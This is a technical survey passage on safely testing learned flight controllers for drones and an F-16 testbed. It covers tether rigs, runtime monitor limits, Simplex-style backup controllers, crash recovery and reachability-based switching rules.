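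Unlike a tether, the turntable for the heading controller had stops that gave every candidate the same starting point without anyone touching the helicopter. The rotors turned the helicopter until it hit a stop at 90 degrees, and then the controller took over for 92 control cycles, or about 7 seconds. The same test followed from the other side.

These rigs also allow reinforcement learning on real hardware. In *Wing-strain-based flight control of flapping-wing drones through reinforcement learning* (2024), researchers trained a small flapping drone that sensed the air only through strain sensors at the base of its wings. They first attached its body to a rotating joint, so it could only fly in a circle, and a spring pulled it back to the start. A fan blew from behind the drone for the first 90 degrees and against it after that. The drone learned to hold a position halfway round the circle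 by adjusting the power of one motor. The joint measured the drone's angle, but the computer used this only to calculate the reward, and the controller never received it.

A second rig added a pin joint that let the drone pitch between −30 and 60 degrees, so it also had to balance. The researchers then tested position control in wind and flight along a path in still air. Adding one kind of movement at a time made it easier to see what the sensors could do, but success on the first rig is weak evidence that the drone could balance, because the joint carried its weight.

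The most restrictive rig is the tandem-wing platform in *A Plug-and-Play Fully On-the-Job Real-Time Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024). It has four wings arranged like a dragonfly's on a bench that stands rigidly on the ground. The wings flap and twist, but the body cannot move, so it cannot crash. A wing that swings more than 90 degrees off course would still hit the support.

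The 2024 version learned in simulation, despite the "on-the-job" in its title. *Real Time Control of Tandem-Wing Experimental Platform Using Concerto Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) ran the controller on a real control computer, but a second computer simulated the wings. Both versions alternate between a standard controller and the learned one, at 2,000 commands a second. The error shrinks over each pair of commands as long as the standard controller removes more of it than the learned one adds. The 2024 version trained stably within the first 500 commands, or a quarter of a second.

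| Source | What the aircraft can do | Where the search or learning ran |
|---|---|---|
| Howard and Elfes | Move within about 22 cm of the anchor, tilt up to 60°, turn up to 160° either way | In flight |
| Jeger and colleagues | Move within about 40 × 20 × 20 cm, rotate freely | In flight |
| Gongora and colleagues, turntable | Turn up to 90° either way | On the rig |
| Gongora and colleagues, stand | Rise up to 1.4 m | On the rig |
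| *Wing-strain-based flight control of flapping-wing drones through reinforcement learning* | Fly in a circle; on the second rig, also pitch from −30° to 60° | On the rig |
| Zhang and colleagues | Flap and twist its wings | In simulation |

The platform's wings are meant for an aircraft called the DDD-1, which can lift itself along a vertical track but cannot yet hover stably. In free flight without active control, it spins continuously. Better wing tracking on the fixed bench may help, but bench tests cannot show whether the aircraft would stay upright.

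Jeger and colleagues instead started with a fixed rig. A robot arm held the LisEagle in the wind tunnel at angles of up to 90 degrees to the airflow while a sensor measured the forces on it. They used those measurements in the model that supplied three of the settings in each run, and the search in flight then found better settings.

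## Monitoring for dangerous states during a flight

A tether limits how far a drone can go, but a badly controlled drone can still shake, overheat its motors or strain against its wires. A monitor checks the drone's measured state against a list of limits many times a second and ends the flight early if the drone exceeds one. The simplest monitors use fixed limits that engineers choose in advance, and need no model of the aircraft.

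### The limits on the CSIRO stand

In 2017, Howard's stand estimated the hexacopter's tilt, heading and rotation rates 400 times a second, its position and speed 60 times and its height 20 times. The flight controller used only the position, height and angles. The speeds and rotation rates were used for scoring and monitoring. The monitor also checked the motor commands and the current the drone drew.

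| What ends the flight | What the limit mainly protects |
|---|---|
| Height above 18 cm | Airframe |
| Horizontal speed above 50 cm/s | Airframe |
| Vertical speed above 25 cm/s | Airframe |
| Roll or pitch above 15° | Airframe |
| Heading more than 45° from its target | Airframe and cables |
| Current above 15 A | Motors |
| Motor commands at their maximum more than 75 times a second | Motors |
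| No movement in the first 5 s | Time |
| On the ground for more than 1 s after flying | Time |

Apart from the 5-second rule, Howard gives no reasons for the limits, but their purposes follow from the damage or delay they would prevent.

The airframe limits are slightly wider than the course requires. The highest target is 14 cm, and the drone can rise 4 cm above it before exceeding the height limit. The heading limit keeps the wires and cables from winding up. The target headings are between 0 and 80 degrees, so a drone within the limit stays between −45 and 125 degrees, well short of the 160 degrees at which the wires stop it.

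The limit on motor commands also gives early warning of a loss of control. A motor at its maximum cannot add thrust, so the drone cannot correct a tilt towards that side. If the stand sends commands 400 times a second, the limit allows a motor to run at its maximum for just under a fifth of the time.

The two time limits matter most at the start of a run. If all 20 candidates in a generation hop and land after 2 seconds, testing them takes one minute with the landing rule. Without it, the drone would sit on the floor for the rest of each 40-second flight, and testing would take more than 13 minutes.

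In 2019, Howard and Elfes raised the current limit to 20 amperes and added a limit of 250 degrees per second on rotation about any axis. Their list leaves out heading error, motor commands at their maximum, and landing, and they do not explain the changes. Their tilt limits look like a misprint, because they allow 60 degrees of roll but only 15 degrees of pitch or heading, on a course that turns the drone to 85 degrees. The 2017 limit of 15 degrees for both roll and pitch is a better guide.

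### How much warning a limit gives

The margin is the gap between a limit and the state in which the drone comes to harm. For tilt, the limit is 15 degrees and the wires stop the drone at about 60. At the rate limit of 250 degrees per second, a drone crosses those 45 degrees in 0.18 seconds, or 45 control cycles at 250 cycles a second. Any faster rotation breaks the rate limit, so 0.18 seconds is roughly the shortest warning the two limits give together.

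The monitor needs only a cycle or so to detect that the drone has passed 15 degrees. The drone's response uses most of the margin, because the motors have to change speed and the rotation then has to slow down. To stop a rotation of 250 degrees per second within 45 degrees, the drone has to decelerate at about 12 radians per second squared. If the motors take 0.03 seconds to respond, the drone rotates 7.5 degrees in that time and then has to decelerate at about 14.5 radians per second squared. A small multirotor with working motors should be able to reach either rate, but a heavy one might not.

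The speed estimate used to check the speed limits lags by about two camera frames, or 0.033 seconds, because it comes from a line fitted to the last five positions. A drone that tilts 15 degrees while holding its height accelerates sideways at about 2.6 metres per second squared. It gains almost 9 cm per second during the delay, so when the estimate reaches the limit of 50 cm per second, the true speed is nearly 59 cm per second. Using fewer positions would shorten the delay but make the estimate noisier.

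### Needless stops and late stops

A monitor can stop a controller that would have recovered, or stop a dangerous one too late. Tightening the monitor's limits reduces late stops but causes more needless ones.

On the CSIRO stand, a needless stop can eliminate a good controller. If the monitor halts a child controller halfway to a score of 128,000, the child scores only 64,000, and a parent with 70,000 stays in the population instead. If the monitor stops a flight too late, the drone may break a propeller, and an unattended stand then sits idle until someone repairs it. The wires make serious damage less likely, so a tethered drone can fly with looser limits than a free one.

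Noisy sensors cause needless stops because the monitor checks so many readings. Suppose the monitor stops the flight when measured tilt exceeds 15 degrees, and each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 degree. If the drone holds a steady tilt of 11 degrees, a reading exceeds the limit only when its error is above four standard deviations, which happens about once in 32,000 readings. But a 40-second flight has 16,000 readings, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. At a steady 10 degrees, it is under half a percent. In effect, the noise lowers the tilt limit by about 4 degrees.

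The monitor could instead wait for three readings in a row above the limit. If sensor errors were independent, this would remove practically all the false alarms, but real errors often last for several readings, so the benefit would be smaller. Waiting would also delay the response by two cycles, or 5 milliseconds, during which a drone rotating at 250 degrees per second tilts another 1.25 degrees. Howard does not say whether his tilt limit waits in this way, but two of his other limits, the count of motor commands and the one-second landing rule, do depend on a period of time.

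The 2019 limit on rotation rate is especially sensitive to noise. The stand calculates the rate from two consecutive angle readings, which are 4 milliseconds apart. A difference of 1 degree amounts to 250 degrees per second, so a single reading that is off by slightly more than 1 degree can end the flight of a drone that isn't rotating.

The limits also have to suit the course. At one point, Howard's drone has to turn from 0 to 80 degrees. If the target changed instantly, the heading error would exceed the 45-degree limit and every flight would end there. Presumably the target turned gradually, as it did in 2019, when it moved at 30 degrees per second. At that rate, a drone that did not respond at all would break the limit after 1.5 seconds. When Howard and Elfes moved the drone to longer wires, the height target rose at up to 20 cm per second. If the limit was still 25 cm per second, climbing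 only slightly too fast would have ended the flight early.

Neither paper reports how many flights each limit ended, so it is unclear how often the stand rejected a good controller. Howard and Elfes report that many controllers that struggled on the longer tether oscillated, and that the monitor then ended their flights early. Those stops were unnecessary only if the oscillations would have died out, which is impossible to tell from the scores.

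Monitors can also fail in ways that rarely arise with a fixed limit on a small drone. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, analysed a planned test in which a neural network would fly a jet in formation with a crewed one. For every command in the system, including the monitor's interventions, they checked whether it could be missing when needed, come in the wrong situation, come too early or too late, or last too long or too short a time. Duration matters for any monitor that later gives control back, because if it does so while the aircraft is still in trouble, it may have to intervene again immediately.

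Hobbs and colleagues also describe a simple way to count needless stops. In an earlier test called Have Raider, a collision-avoidance system on the aircraft only recorded when it would have stepped in, while a human safety pilot was responsible for avoiding collisions. Engineers can compare this kind of record with what happened in flight and adjust the limits before they let the system act. On a drone that can crash in under a second, this works only if something else protects the aircraft while the system is just recording.

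In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer used reinforcement learning to train a program that decides when to switch to a recovery controller. They note that the recovery controller is safe but usually disrupts the aircraft's task, so a monitor has to weigh safety against efficiency. A learned rule can balance the two better than fixed limits, but engineers can check a limit of 15 degrees much more easily.

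### When the measurements are wrong

A monitor can only check the measured state against its limits. If the motion sensor reads 10 degrees too low, a drone leaning 20 degrees appears to lean 10, and the monitor lets it continue. The flight controller usually relies on the same sensor, so its error also makes the controller fly the drone wrongly while the monitor can't detect the problem.

Wrong measurements can also stop a drone that is flying well. If the drone is hovering in place and a camera measurement of the newest of the five positions is off by 5 cm, the fitted line gives a speed of 60 cm per second, and the monitor ends the flight. This is one reason the stand's software checks for faulty trials, such as those with a blocked tracking light, and reruns them. If the software kept reporting the last known position while the light was blocked, the estimated speed would fall to zero,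 and the monitor would miss a drone heading for the edge.

Checking signals from different sensors helps detect danger when one sensor fails. The limit on electric current doesn't depend on the camera, range finder or motion sensor, so a drone pulling on its wires at high power may exceed it even if a range finder fault hides the drone's height.

### More than 200 limits on a fighter jet

The US Air Force Test Pilot School uses fixed limits on the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. Learned agents began flying it in December 2022, according to *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) by DARPA, the US military's research agency. A jet can't fly on a tether, so its safety depends on the monitor and on a pilot in the cockpit.

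According to the aviation news outlet The Air Current, the jet's safety system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot. The school gave the jet more computing power for learned agents in 2022 but left the trips unchanged.

Hobbs and colleagues explain that the trips confine each test to a smaller envelope than the one in which an F-16 can fly, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover. A 15-degree limit on a drone whose wires stop it at 60 degrees also leaves a margin, but the F-16's margin must cover the pilot's reaction too. After a trip, the jet handles like an ordinary F-16. Calspan, a company that helps operate the aircraft, adds that the test software runs alongside the original flight control computer.

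With trips, engineers also don't have to prove that an agent is safe before it flies. Hobbs and colleagues write that traditional verification of an autonomous controller could take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. The trips don't depend on how the agent chooses its commands, so engineers can replace the agent and keep the same safety system.

Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, has flown as a safety pilot with learned agents on board. He told The Air Current that a trip can be "disconcerting" because things still seem to be going badly at first and then slowly improve. The aircraft keeps its momentum after the switch, as a drone does. Gray said that the trips "protect the airplane very, very well" and that the school rated all these flight tests as low risk, which means no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

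Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights in less than a year. In mock dogfights against crewed F-16s, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, a speed that covers that distance in about 1.1 seconds. The safety pilots never had to switch the agent off during the dogfights. Kohler does not say how often the automatic trips switched it off.

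The X-62A's safety system probably saved time overall. Testing on that aircraft let the programme skip a planned phase with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more. A team without a protected aircraft would have had to start with smaller ones. DARPA reports that the agents behaved somewhat differently in flight than in simulation but caused no major problems.

The trips restrict what a test can show. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system which cuts out at a limit can be too restrictive for manoeuvres at the edge of the envelope, because each intervention interrupts the task. The paper's software, Guardrails, blends the pilot's command with a safe manoeuvre in a proportion set by a number $\lambda$, which runs from 0, where the pilot has full control, to 1, where the safe manoeuvre does. The software raises $\lambda$ as the aircraft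 nears the boundary of the states from which it can recover, which it calculates from a model of the aircraft's motion.

Tests of Guardrails on the X-62A covered 14 scenarios over five flights, with limits on g-forces, altitude and flight area. The pilot sometimes tried to break the limits, and Guardrails enforced them every time. A person flew the jet in all these tests, so the results do not show how a learned agent would respond when the software alters its commands. An agent trained without Guardrails might keep pushing against a limit, as a PID controller's integral term does against a taut tether.

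In 2026, the school tested other kinds of monitor. The Aviationist reported in February on a project called Have Remy, in which an agent from the aircraft maker Lockheed Martin flew missile-evasion manoeuvres at more than 100 test points. Students at the school also gave feedback on algorithms that check whether an agent performs in flight as it did in simulation. Such a check could reveal a problem while the aircraft is still well inside all its limits. It could also cause needless stops by flagging an agent that flies safely but differently than it did in simulation.

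Two further test programmes ran in April. In one, agents used data from an infrared sensor to steer the jet towards airborne targets. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) reports that the other programme tested improved safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its user, but gives no results.

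By July, learned agents were also flying standard F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The engineers fitted these jets with a kit that connects the agent to the flight controls without changing the aircraft's core software. According to DARPA (2026), a pilot on board monitors the agent and can take control by flipping a switch.

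## Taking over and recovering when a controller fails

When a monitor stops a controller, the drone is still moving and has to be brought to rest. The stand can cut the motors and let the drone fall, or hand control to a backup controller or a person. The best choice depends mainly on how high the drone is and how quickly its situation can get worse.

### Falling, or handing over

Cutting the motors is the most dependable response to a controller failure when a drone is flying low over padding, because it needs no sensors and no second controller. A drone that falls from 18 cm, the height limit on the CSIRO stand, lands after 0.19 seconds at 1.9 metres per second, which foam matting can absorb. The landing speed rises to 6.3 metres per second from 2 metres and 14 metres per second from 10 metres, so this method suits only low flight over padding.

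Howard and Elfes write that the CSIRO stand's monitoring software "safely terminates" a dangerous flight, and they list recovery of the drone among the stand's functions. Howard also mentions recovery from dangerous states. None of these descriptions specifies whether the motors stop or another controller brings the drone down.

Handing over to a person takes height and time. A drone without thrust falls 31 cm in the quarter of a second that a person needs to react, and the pilot still has to work out which way it is tilting. The X-62A jet can hand control to its safety pilot because it flies thousands of metres up, which leaves the pilot enough time to take over.

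An automatic system may also need to take over when a human pilot fails. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 student who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The jet dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor shouted to him over the radio. An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

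A drone several metres up is too high to drop and too quick for a person, so it needs a backup controller.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard way to arrange such a takeover is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It combines the controller under test, a simpler backup controller that engineers trust, and a rule for choosing between them.

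At every control step, the controller under test outputs a command. The decision rule calculates where that command would take the aircraft by the next step. If the backup controller could still keep the aircraft safe from there, the command goes to the motors. Otherwise the rule discards it and the backup controller takes over.

The rule for switching to the backup controller has to look ahead because a violation can become unavoidable before the aircraft has broken any limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but which no driver could stop in time. The safe set contains only the states from which the backup controller can still avoid every forbidden state, so it is smaller than the set of allowed states.

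Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, illustrate this with a ground rover whose backup controller only brakes. From speed $v$, with deceleration $a$, it needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 2 metres per second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, that is 1 metre. Suppose the rover is 1.15 metres from a rock, and the controller under test proposes to keep going for another tenth of a second. That would leave 0.95 metres, which is too little, so the rule switches now and the rover stops 15 cm short of the rock. For a multirotor, the same boundary depends on tilt, rotation and speed together and takes far more work to compute.

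As with the X-62A's safety trips, engineers have to verify the backup controller and the rule only once, even if an evolutionary search then flies thousands of candidates.

### Checking a plan instead of proving the backup safe

Verifying the backup controller and its switching rule is the hard part. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) explain that engineers can compute both directly if the equations of motion and the limits are linear. No direct method exists for nonlinear systems, such as a tilting multirotor.

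An engineer can underestimate the safe set as a precaution, but this causes needless stops. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce these stops by using several backup controllers and choosing among them to suit the situation. They do the heavy calculation in advance. On a ground robot, the runtime decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

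Mehmood and colleagues drop the requirement to prove the backup controller safe. Instead, the computer keeps a stored plan, a list of commands that it has already checked. At each step, the controller under test proposes one command, and the backup controller builds a plan that begins with it. For a drone, the plan might be the proposed command, then braking, then landing. The computer simulates the plan with a model of the aircraft. If the plan avoids every forbidden state and ends in a state where the aircraft can stay indefinitely, it replaces the stored plan, and the aircraft carries out its first command. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the aircraft carries out the next command of the stored plan.

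The aircraft therefore always follows a plan that has passed the check, however bad the two controllers are. The proof assumes that the initial plan is safe and the check is correct. Mehmood and colleagues tested the method on simulated groups of F-16s whose neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. With the networks alone, two aircraft collided. With the stored plans, 15 aircraft crossed a circle in a roundabout-like pattern, staying at least 1,500 feet apart.

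This makes safety depend on the model instead of the backup controller. Using it on the CSIRO stand would give up the advantage of needing no model of the drone. The check would also have to allow for every gust the fan might produce, and a wide allowance would make it reject many harmless commands.

### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the backup controller keeps control once it has taken over. This is fine when each flight tests one candidate controller, since the test is over once the candidate fails. But if a single controller is learning during a long flight, switching to the backup would end the learning.

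If the backup controller returned control at the same boundary where it took over, the controller under test would probably repeat its mistake, and control could switch back and forth many times a second. Phan and colleagues propose two stricter alternatives. One is to return control only when the aircraft is a set distance inside the boundary. The other is to simulate the controller under test for some time ahead and return control only if it would not trigger another switch.

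Phan and colleagues also retrain the neural network while it is not in control. The network keeps producing commands, and the computer simulates each one for one step without carrying it out. Any command that would have taken the system out of the safe set gets a large penalty. They tested this on a rover among obstacles and on an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin, but not on an aircraft.

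One of their experiments tested how a safety measure affects learning. They trained networks to balance a pole, with a backup controller that stepped in whenever a command was unrecoverable. In one version, the network learned from the backup controller's corrected command and the trial continued. In the other, the network learned from its own bad command, with a penalty, and the backup controller then ended the trial safely. After a million training steps, they tested each network from the same 1,000 random starting positions. The networks that had learned from corrections gave an unrecoverable command in every trial, while those that had learned from penalties gave none. The result was the same for both learning algorithms they tried.

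The likely reason is that the corrected networks never experienced bad outcomes from their own commands, so they learned to rely on a backup controller that was missing in the test. The CSIRO score avoids this problem because a candidate gains no points after the monitor stops it. If a backup controller finished the course and those points counted, evolution would favour candidates that triggered the backup.

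### Recovering from a tumble

A backup controller that takes over when the drone is tilted 15 degrees can recover it easily. If the drone is already tumbling, the controller has to stop the rotation first, then turn the drone until its thrust points upward, then stop the fall, and only then return to a position.

The order follows from how a multirotor flies. If its motors can lift twice its weight, then at a tilt of $\theta$ and full power its upward acceleration is

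$$a = g\,(2\cos\theta - 1)$$

This is zero at 60 degrees. At steeper tilts the drone falls even at full power, and beyond 90 degrees more power makes it fall faster. Position comes last because the drone can move sideways only by tilting again, and a tumble often leaves the computer without a usable position estimate.

An upside-down drone would need about 2.5 metres of height to recover, more than the whole height of the CSIRO stand. This estimate assumes the drone can change its rotation rate at 50 radians per second squared, so it takes about half a second to turn over and stop turning. Ignoring thrust during the turn, it falls 1.2 metres in that time and reaches 4.9 metres per second. At full power it needs another 1.2 metres to stop.

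If the same drone has tilted only 15 degrees and is rotating at 250 degrees per second, it can stop the rotation and level out in under 0.3 seconds, sinking about 4 cm even if it holds hover thrust throughout. The drone therefore loses much less height when the monitor acts early.

Matthias Faessler and colleagues at the University of Zurich showed the full recovery sequence on a real quadrotor in 2015. The drone carried one camera, motion sensors, a distance sensor and a smartphone processor that did all the computing on board. They threw it into the air by hand, often hard. It first levelled itself and held its height using the motion and distance sensors. Then it restarted the software that estimates its position from camera images and used that estimate to hold still. The team's Robohub article, *Quadrotor automatically recovers from failure or aggressive launch, without GPS*, reports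 successful recoveries in several hundred throws, indoors and outdoors, but doesn't give the number of failures.

Recovering from a throw is easier than recovering from most failures. A drone thrown upward at 3 metres per second has about 0.6 seconds to recover before it falls back to the height of the hand. It also has nothing to hit on the way, and its sensors haven't just been jolted by an impact.

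### Getting up from the floor

If the drone hits the floor, it may end up on its back. An ordinary quadrotor cannot take off upside down, because its propellers push it into the floor. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* describes a quadrotor whose motors can reverse. It lifts off upside down, turns over in the air and switches its motors back to their normal direction.

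A small neural network with memory controls the manoeuvre. Fifty times a second, it receives readings from the motion sensors, a distance sensor and the downward camera, plus two signals that show whether the distance and camera readings are valid. It outputs a total thrust and three rotation rates. The memory lets it infer speed and drift from past readings, so it needs no separate estimate of position. A conventional controller turns the network's output into motor speeds and corrects for unexpected torques.

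The researchers trained the network entirely in simulation, in about 30 minutes on a desktop computer. During training, a second network scored the first one's choices using the drone's true position and speed. The drone recovered in 95% of 5,000 simulated trials, but in just 7% when the second network received only the same sensor readings as the first.

On the real drone, five of the ten trials in each condition began with the drone upside down. It recovered in all ten undisturbed trials, eight of ten in wind, and eight of ten with added weight. Successful recoveries took between 1.2 and 1.4 seconds on average. The real and simulated success rates are not comparable, because success in the real trials required only recovering without a crash, while in simulation the drone also had to finish near its target. Even without wind, the real drone drifted 53 cm on average, nearly the full width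 of the space in which CSIRO's hexacopter flew.

### Recovering from a collision in the air

A drone that hits a wall and stays in the air may lose its speed estimate. Hermeler, Girardi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *REFLEX* with a 371-gram quadrotor whose soft, ring-shaped frame survives head-on collisions. They flew it into a wooden wall at about 5 metres per second, with the PX4 autopilot in control.

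PX4 rejects any velocity measurement that differs too much from its own prediction, which normally protects it from sensor glitches. But collisions reversed the drone's velocity within tens of milliseconds, so PX4 rejected the correct measurements for at least a second. In one trial, the drone rebounded at more than 4 metres per second while its estimated speed stayed near zero. The standard autopilot recovered in only one of 14 collisions, and ten of the others ended in a safety net.

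REFLEX is an extra flight mode that runs on the drone's own flight controller. Its neural network has only 6,916 parameters and uses acceleration, rotation rates, the direction of gravity and its own last command, which stay roughly right after a collision. It ignores the faulty estimates of position and speed. The software restarts those estimates 0.3 seconds after REFLEX takes over, while the network steadies the drone.

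The software then uses a rule to determine when to hand control back, much as in Neural Simplex. For a tenth of a second, the tilt must stay below 20 degrees, the rotation must be slow, and the speed estimate must be reasonably consistent with new measurements. If this has not happened after 1.5 seconds, the software hands control back anyway.

| Test | Learned recovery | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
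| From the floor, undisturbed | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| From the floor, in wind | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| From the floor, with added weight | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Wall collision at 3 m/s | 9 of 11 | 10 of 15 |
| Wall collision at 5 m/s | 19 of 22 | 1 of 14 |

The floor tests compare the method with a version that uses a simpler low-level controller, and the collision tests compare it with the standard autopilot. Only the difference at 5 metres per second is too large to be due to chance.

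All three REFLEX failures at that speed happened after the software had handed control back. In one, the velocity estimate soon pointed the wrong way and the pilot had to take over. In another, the autopilot switched to a different estimate with a similar error and flew the drone back towards the wall. In the third, the drone was climbing at 2.5 metres per second while its estimate showed a slight descent, and the handback check missed the error. Hermeler and colleagues plan to keep monitoring the estimates after handback.

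The REFLEX experiments did not include a conventional recovery controller with the same restart and handback steps, so it is unclear how much of the success comes from the learned network. The drone relied on a motion-capture system for position and speed measurements, and an external signal triggered REFLEX.

### What recovery adds to unattended testing

The last 15 trials at 5 metres per second took place in one flight, about 21 seconds apart. The drone recovered every time without landing or repairs, so a crash need not end a test session. Reversible motors could also help keep a session going on CSIRO's 62 cm tether, which is long enough for a drone to turn over and land on its back. With ordinary motors, someone would then have to set it upright.

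But a stand that tests poor controllers all day will see many crashes. If a drone recovers from 19 in 22 crashes, a session lasts about seven crashes on average. Even with a 99% recovery rate, the average is only a hundred, and a single evolutionary run can test several hundred candidates. Recovery software can therefore supplement a tether but not yet replace it.

Recovery from a collision depends as much on the frame as on the software. Hermeler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same controller recovered from every collision at 3.5 metres per second on a flexible frame and from none on a rigid frame, the kind most research drones have.

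A learned recovery controller also has to go through the kind of testing it is supposed to make safe. Hermeler and colleagues first recorded 47 real collisions to train theirs, then tested it with a net and a pilot standing by. Its 22 nearly head-on collisions with one flat wall do not show which states it will work from, so they cannot serve as the proof that Simplex requires. Black-Box Simplex accepts an unproven backup controller, but its check starts from the aircraft's current state, which the computer gets wrong after a hard collision.

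Testing the recovery controller is at least less work than testing every candidate, because it can stay the same while the candidates change. Fifteen recoveries in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, a team would need about 300 in a row. At 21 seconds each, 300 collision tests would take less than two hours, if the airframe and batteries last.

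## Computing the last moment at which a takeover still works

A fixed height limit does not account for how fast the drone is moving. A drone hovering 30 cm above the floor is safe, but one falling past that height at 4 metres per second will usually hit the floor whatever its controller does. A limit high enough to protect the falling drone would stop the hovering one unnecessarily.

Reachability analysis uses a model of the drone's motion to compute which combinations of height and speed belong to the safe set, and therefore where a Simplex-style switch to the backup controller has to happen.

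### Stopping distance and caution

Suppose a drone at full thrust accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. If it is falling at 2 metres per second, it needs 2² / (2 × 9.8) = 0.20 metres to stop. A gust, a weak battery or a worn propeller can reduce its braking. If engineers allow for an error of up to 1.5 metres per second squared, they can count on only 8.3, and the drone needs 0.24 metres. An allowance of 5 raises the distance to 0.42 metres.

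| Falling speed | Stopping distance, no allowance | Allowance of 1.5 m/s² | Allowance of 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.05 m | 0.06 m | 0.10 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.24 m | 0.42 m |
| 4 m/s | 0.82 m | 0.96 m | 1.67 m |

A larger allowance therefore leaves fewer states in which the drone can learn. In a room 2.8 metres high, with the allowance of 5, a drone falling at 4 metres per second is inside the safe set only in the top 40% of the room. If the best controller for a task dives faster than the safe set permits, the learning method never finds it. With an allowance of 9.8, no braking would be guaranteed, and the safe set would be empty. An allowance that is too small is dangerous because the backup controller starts to brake too late.

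Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safe set also depends on the backup controller. With the allowance of 1.5, a backup that used three quarters of full thrust would need 0.59 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, compared with 0.24 metres at full thrust. Reachability analysis computes the best possible backup controller along with the largest safe set.

### A game against the worst disturbance

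Fisac and colleagues tried this on the quadrotors of STARMAC, a research testbed run by Stanford and Berkeley. Their model covers only vertical flight:

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = k_T u + g + k_0 + d(x)$$

Here $x_1$ is the height, $x_2$ is the vertical speed, $u$ is the thrust command between 0 and 1, and $g$ is −9.8 metres per second squared. The team found the constants $k_T$ and $k_0$ by running the motors while the drone sat on a scale and reading how much lighter it became. The disturbance $d(x)$ represents everything the equations leave out and may vary with height and speed. The drone has to stay between the floor at 0 metres and the ceiling at 2.8 metres.

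The analysis treats the flight as a game in which one player chooses the thrust and an opponent chooses the most harmful disturbance within the allowed range. A drone that can survive this opponent can survive any real disturbance in that range.

Let $l(x)$ be the distance to the floor or the ceiling, whichever is nearer. The safety value $V(x)$ is the smallest such distance over the whole future flight, if both players choose as well as they can. With time cut into short steps, it satisfies

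$$V(x) = \min\left\{\, l(x),\; \max_{u}\,\min_{d}\, V(x') \right\}$$

where $x'$ is the state one step later. The opponent moves second, so the disturbance can respond to the thrust. The computer lays a grid over all heights and speeds, starts with $V = l$ everywhere, and applies the rule again and again until the values stop changing. Each round takes in dangers one step further into the future.

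With the numbers from the worked example and an allowance of 1.5, a drone at 1 metre that is falling at 2 metres per second has a safety value of 1 − 0.24 = 0.76 metres. At a falling speed of 5 metres per second it would need 1.51 metres to stop, so its safety value is −0.51 and it is already lost. The switching rule is then short:

$$\text{command} = \begin{cases} \text{learning controller} & \text{if } V(x) > 0 \\ \text{backup controller} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

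The backup controller gives whichever thrust raises $V$ fastest against the worst disturbance, which in this model is always full thrust or none. Fisac and colleagues chose this over changing the learning controller's command only as much as safety required, because the stronger response restores the most margin, which helps if the model is wrong. The computer stores $V$ and the backup commands in tables, so a check during flight takes almost no time.

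### A first flight with every gain at zero

In the first experiment, a reinforcement learning method had to find the gains of a height controller for a Pelican quadrotor. The controller was similar to a PID controller but had separate gains for climbing and descending. The team deliberately chose a bad starting point, with all the gains at zero. The target height switched abruptly between 1.5 metres and 0.1 metres, and the team allowed for a disturbance of up to 1.5 metres per second squared in either direction.

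The drone started in mid-air and fell because the controller, with its gains at zero, gave no thrust. When the drone reached the edge of the safe set, the backup controller commanded full thrust, and the drone stopped and hovered just above the floor.

The margin can be narrow. In the worked example, a drone that drops from 1.5 metres reaches the edge of its safe set after 0.37 seconds, at a height of 0.81 metres and a speed of 3.7 metres per second. If no disturbance acts, it stops with 12 cm of the allowance left above the floor.

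For some seconds afterwards, control switched back and forth near the edge of the safe set. At about 40 seconds the learning controller managed to climb towards its target and kept control for longer. The drone never crashed, and by 60 seconds it roughly followed the target, with the backup controller stepping in only during the steep descents.

### Why interventions slow learning

The method in this experiment learns "on-policy", meaning it improves a controller by observing the effects of that controller's own commands. It therefore learns nothing about the gains under test while the backup controller is flying. Poor controllers trigger the most interventions, so learning was slowest at the start, when the controller needed the most correction. Fisac and colleagues did not measure the delay, because without the backup controller the drone would have hit the floor in about half a second.

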